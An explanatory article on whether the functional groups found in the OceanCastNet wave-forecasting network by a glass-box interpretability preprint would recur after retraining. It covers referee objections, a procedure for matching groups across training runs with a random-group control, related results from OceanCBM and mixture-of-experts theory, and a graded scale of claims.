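The lack of retraining is one of the main objections in *Review of "A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules"*. The referee welcomes the attempt to describe a network in terms of physical oceanography, but suspects the roles could be artifacts of the architecture, the training data or the method of interpretation. The roles may depend on the built-in division into eight groups. The preprint contains no test across random seeds, independent training runs, checkpoints (weights saved during training), model widths or numbers of groups. The referee asks the authors either to repeat the analysis on several independently trained models or to limit their claims to one trained instance of version 1.0.

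The referee also raises "possible circularity" without saying where it enters. One likely place is the step from hypothesis to test. Zhang and colleagues used the weights and contribution shares to propose a role for each group, then used removal to verify it. But Groups 3 and 1 had similar patterns of active filters and modest shares, and all eight groups had similar connections to the wind at the encoder, so those figures don't distinguish wind input from dissipation. If the labels came from the removal experiments, those experiments can't independently test them.

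The researchers had a label in mind before they assigned it to Group 5. They had found no component for the transfer of energy between waves of different lengths, so they looked for one among the remaining groups. An energy budget was also a natural framework to use, since *OceanCastNet* (2024) had already described the model as "energy-balanced".

Searching eight groups for a familiar process makes a chance resemblance more likely. If none of the groups had a special role and each independently had a 10% chance of producing a map that looks like wind-sea, the chance of at least one such map would be 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

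The referee found few quantitative measures in the preprint and many heatmaps without estimates of uncertainty. The referee prefers the term "decoded contribution magnitude" to "physical energy", because the size of a decoded contribution is not necessarily wave energy, and "energy" makes no sense for wave period or direction. The discussion of Group 4's removal attributes the steering of the waves to Group 1, apparently by mistake. The direction plots don't specify whether waves come from the plotted direction or travel towards it. Without Group 4, the directions cluster between 0 and 90 degrees, so a reader can't tell whether those waves come from the north-east or travel towards it.

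Even so, Zhang and colleagues have a reasonable case that Group 3 is linked to wind-sea in this model. Its decoded map is strongest in the storm tracks, high waves vanish without it, and its contribution rises with the wind. The wind sweep is especially useful because it could have contradicted the label, for example if the group had contributed the same amount in every wind. They repeatedly tie their findings to version 1.0, and anyone can check them using the public archive, although they do not list training code among its contents.

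The preprint suggests that other trained versions of the model exist. When Zhang and colleagues removed Groups 1 and 4 together, the forecast collapsed, which they contrast with an apparent linear cancellation in "other model iterations". They do not describe those iterations. If the weights still exist, analysing them would be the easiest first test of whether the roles persist, though any design changes between versions would make a difference in roles hard to interpret.

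The discussion of Zhang and colleagues' preprint had been extended and was still open in late June 2026. There has been no sign since then of a public reply from them, a second review or a revised manuscript.

### Matching groups by function

OceanCastNet's group numbers are arbitrary, so Group 3 in a retrained model need not have the same role as Group 3 in the original. Exchanging Groups 3 and 6 throughout the network (their encoder weights and positional embeddings, filters, rows and columns in the channel MLPs, normalisation factors and decoder slices) leaves the forecast unchanged apart from rounding. The eight groups can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways, and nothing in the design makes one arrangement more likely than another. Even if every run produced a wind-input group, it would be number 3 in only about one run in eight.

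The analyst therefore has to pair groups by what they do:

1. Train several models with new random seeds but the same data and design, and confirm that they forecast about as well as the original.
2. In each model, replace one group at a time with its mean for each patch, run a single six-hour pass, and subtract the result from the intact forecast. This gives an ablation map for each group and date.
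3. For each date, subtract the average of the eight maps from every map.
4. Correlate each group's maps in one model with each group's maps in another, over all ocean patches and dates, weighting by area. The result is an 8 by 8 table of correlations.
5. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation.
6. Recalculate the correlations for that pairing on dates that played no part in choosing it.
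7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with random sets of features in place of the real groups.

The maps for different dates should stay separate because replacing a group with its mean raises the predicted waves on some days and lowers them on others. These changes would largely cancel in a yearly average.

Step 3 removes the part of the maps common to all the groups. Waves vary most in the storm tracks, so removing almost anything has its largest effect there. Two groups with quite different roles could have highly correlated maps for this reason alone.

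The pairing should maximise the total correlation, because taking the best match first can give a lower total. Suppose Group A in one model has correlations of 0.9 and 0.8 with Groups X and Y in another, and Group B has correlations of 0.8 and 0.1. Pairing A with X first forces B to pair with Y, for a total of 1.0. Pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.6. A computer can easily check all 40,320 pairings, but the best of so many will look good partly by luck, so step 6 uses new dates.

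### Random groups as a control

For the control, the analyst randomly divides the 768 features of each model into eight sets of 96 and treats them like the real groups. A random set contains on average 12 features from each real group, so its map is a blend of all eight roles. Without step 3, random sets from two models could match very well because every blend resembles the average. After step 3, the correlations between random sets show how good a match the procedure produces when there are no consistent roles.

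If Group 3 has a correlation of 0.7 with its partner in each new model, while only 5% of random sets exceed 0.3, the networks have probably learned a similar function in a single group each time. This does not show that the function is wind input. The analyst should test that label with evidence not used in the matching, such as the partner's response to scaled winds or the referee's comparison of seas with different swell fractions.

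A weak match may mean that the role is absent from the new model or that two groups share it. The analyst can check for sharing by removing groups two at a time and comparing the resulting maps with Group 3's. There are only 28 pairs to try, but the control must then also include pairs of random sets, because a larger search produces better matches by chance.

The number of runs limits how general the conclusion can be. Even if all five new models contain a wind-input group, the role could still be absent from a large minority of runs. A role that appears in only 55% of runs has a 5% chance of appearing in all five. With ten runs, a role would need to appear in 74% of runs to have the same 5% chance of appearing in all ten.

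Changing the seed doesn't change the eight-group design, so the analyst should also train models with different group sizes, such as 4 groups of 192 features and 16 groups of 48. Groups can't be paired one to one across these designs, so the analyst can look for the smallest set of groups whose joint removal reproduces Group 3's map. If wind-sea always occupies a single group, whatever its size, the role probably follows the designers' group boundaries. If it takes up about 96 features each time, and therefore two of the 16 smaller groups, the group size matters less.

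Checkpoints from a single run are easier to compare than models from separate runs, because each group keeps the same number throughout training. Comparing them can show when a role appeared and whether it had stopped changing by the end, but not whether it would develop in another run.

### Five versions of an ocean model

Evidence from retrained ocean models is scarce, but *OceanCBM* (Suri, Ringel and Sonnewald, 2026) compares five versions of a network that were trained from different random weights and ended with similar skill but different internal weights. Each version uses six months of North Atlantic data to predict the next month's heat content in the ocean's mixed layer, the well-stirred water near the surface. This heat content is a precursor of marine heatwaves.

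OceanCBM is a concept bottleneck model, which must calculate a few intermediate maps and then combine them in one linear layer to make its forecast. Four of its five maps have a physical name and a training target: vertical shear, buoyancy frequency, heat flux entrainment, and the rate at which the mixed layer deepens. The fifth, the "free concept", has no target and can hold whatever else helps the forecast. For comparison, Suri and colleagues trained models without the free concept and models whose intermediate maps had no targets, using the same five random seeds for each design.

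The three designs had nearly identical skill. Their seasonal anomaly correlations, which compare predicted and actual departures from the usual value for the month, were all between 0.911 and 0.922. Neither alternative differed from OceanCBM by more than 0.0015 in any season.

Suri and colleagues measured how much a model used each intermediate map by that map's share of the absolute weights in the last linear layer. Without the free concept, some models relied mostly on vertical shear and others on a combination of heat flux entrainment and the deepening rate. The models without targets showed no clear strategy. OceanCBM's five versions agreed more closely but still differed, although they forecast about equally well. The researchers conclude that training an ensemble is necessary, but they show the spread only in a chart, without quantifying it.

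The comparison with the untargeted models is less convincing than it looks because some of the apparent disagreement could be relabelling. Their intermediate maps are numbered arbitrarily, like OceanCastNet's groups, and the researchers describe no step for matching them. Rescaling can also distort the comparison, as it can with OceanCastNet's filter weights.

The result for the models without a free concept is stronger because their maps have fixed names and targets. But weight can still shift between correlated concepts with little effect on the forecast. If shear and deepening always had the same value, weights of 1 and 0 would give the same forecast as weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Removing each concept in turn would be a useful further check, preferably along with removing correlated concepts together.

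Training a map to match a named quantity does not guarantee that the map holds only that quantity. Models without a free concept predicted vertical shear less accurately, with seasonal correlations of 0.53 to 0.57, compared with 0.58 to 0.67 for OceanCBM. Suri and colleagues suggest that the free concept absorbs variation that would otherwise end up in the shear map.

OceanCastNet's groups had no physical targets during training, so they most resemble the untargeted maps. This is a good reason to expect their roles to vary between runs, but OceanCBM differs too much from OceanCastNet for us to estimate the size of that variation from it.

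### When an accurate whole identifies its parts

There are models whose parts can be recovered from accurate predictions. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, derive conditions for this in a mixture of experts, a model that combines several prediction functions, or experts, with weights that depend on the input. In their version, the probability of an outcome y given an input x is

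p(y | x) = Σ π_j(x) φ(y − h_j(x)),

where h_j(x) is the prediction of expert j, π_j(x) is its weight, and φ is a bell curve of known width. The experts thus describe alternative outcomes, each with its own bell curve.

When two experts make similar predictions, their curves overlap, and changes in one can partly compensate for changes in the other. Suppose two equally weighted experts predict waves of 2.9 and 3.1 metres. Changing these to 2.8 and 3.2 metres leaves the mean at 3 metres. If each curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the overall variance rises only from 0.26 to 0.29 m², so it takes many observations to tell the two versions apart.

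With n observations, the error in the whole distribution shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), however similar the experts are. For k experts that are all active, the upper bound on the error in each individual expert is larger by a factor of

Δ^−(2k − 2),

where Δ is the smallest average distance between any two experts. With eight experts, the exponent is −14. Halving the distance between the closest two then makes the bound 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times larger, and offsetting this would take about 268 million times as many observations, ignoring the logarithm. These are upper bounds, and Nguyen and colleagues have not shown that the actual errors grow this fast.

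The penalty is smaller when the experts form well-separated clusters, because the exponent then depends on the size of the largest cluster. With four pairs of experts, halving the distance within the pairs makes the bound only four times larger. If only one expert is active for each input, the penalty disappears for the function the model selects. Even then, an expert may not be recoverable where it is inactive, because the data contain no direct information about it there.

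The guarantees for individual experts also require that:

- the analyst knows the number of experts, and the true process has the form that the model assumes;
- the experts are distinct, and their differences are not confined to a small part of the input range;
- the fitting procedure finds the best possible fit;
- the experts are smooth functions of a kind that excludes general ReLU networks.

Nguyen and colleagues verify the conditions for linear experts. Even when all the conditions hold, the experts can be recovered only up to a permutation of their labels.

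This theory does not apply to OceanCastNet, because its groups exchange information in every block and their decoded contributions add up to a single forecast instead of describing alternative outcomes. If one group's contribution rose by 0.5 metres and another's fell by 0.5 metres, the forecast would be the same, so forecast accuracy alone does not determine each group's contribution. Training might still favour one way of dividing the forecast among the groups, perhaps because it is easier to learn, but establishing that requires retraining the model.

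### A graded scale of claims

Different claims about a component require different evidence. The claims have no strict order, because the forecast may depend on a component whose contents nobody can read, and a component that is easy to read may go unused. Any of these claims can be tested for stability across retraining, so the analyst should specify which result recurred. Giving a component a physical name such as "wind-input operator" requires at least evidence that the forecast depends on the component and that the component's effect depends specifically on the wind. If the name is meant to describe OceanCastNet's design in general, these results must also recur after retraining.

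| Claim | Least evidence required | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The component is active. | Its updates are large compared with those of other components on real forecasts, by a measure that rescaling cannot change. | Whether anything uses the updates |
| Its contents are readable. | A decoder recovers a named quantity on forecasts outside its training data, and does so better than from random sets of features of the same size. | Whether the model uses that quantity |
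| The forecast needs it. | Replacing it with plausible values changes the forecast more than doing the same to random sets of equal size. A claim that it improves the forecast also requires a comparison with observations. | Which route the effect takes |
| A named receiver uses its output. | Altering only the route to that receiver changes the forecast, and a second reference input shows what kind of information passes along it. | Whether another trained network has the same route |
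| The role is stable across training runs. | Components matched by function give the same result in several independently trained models, and the match is better than for random groups. | Whether the role persists with other designs or training data |
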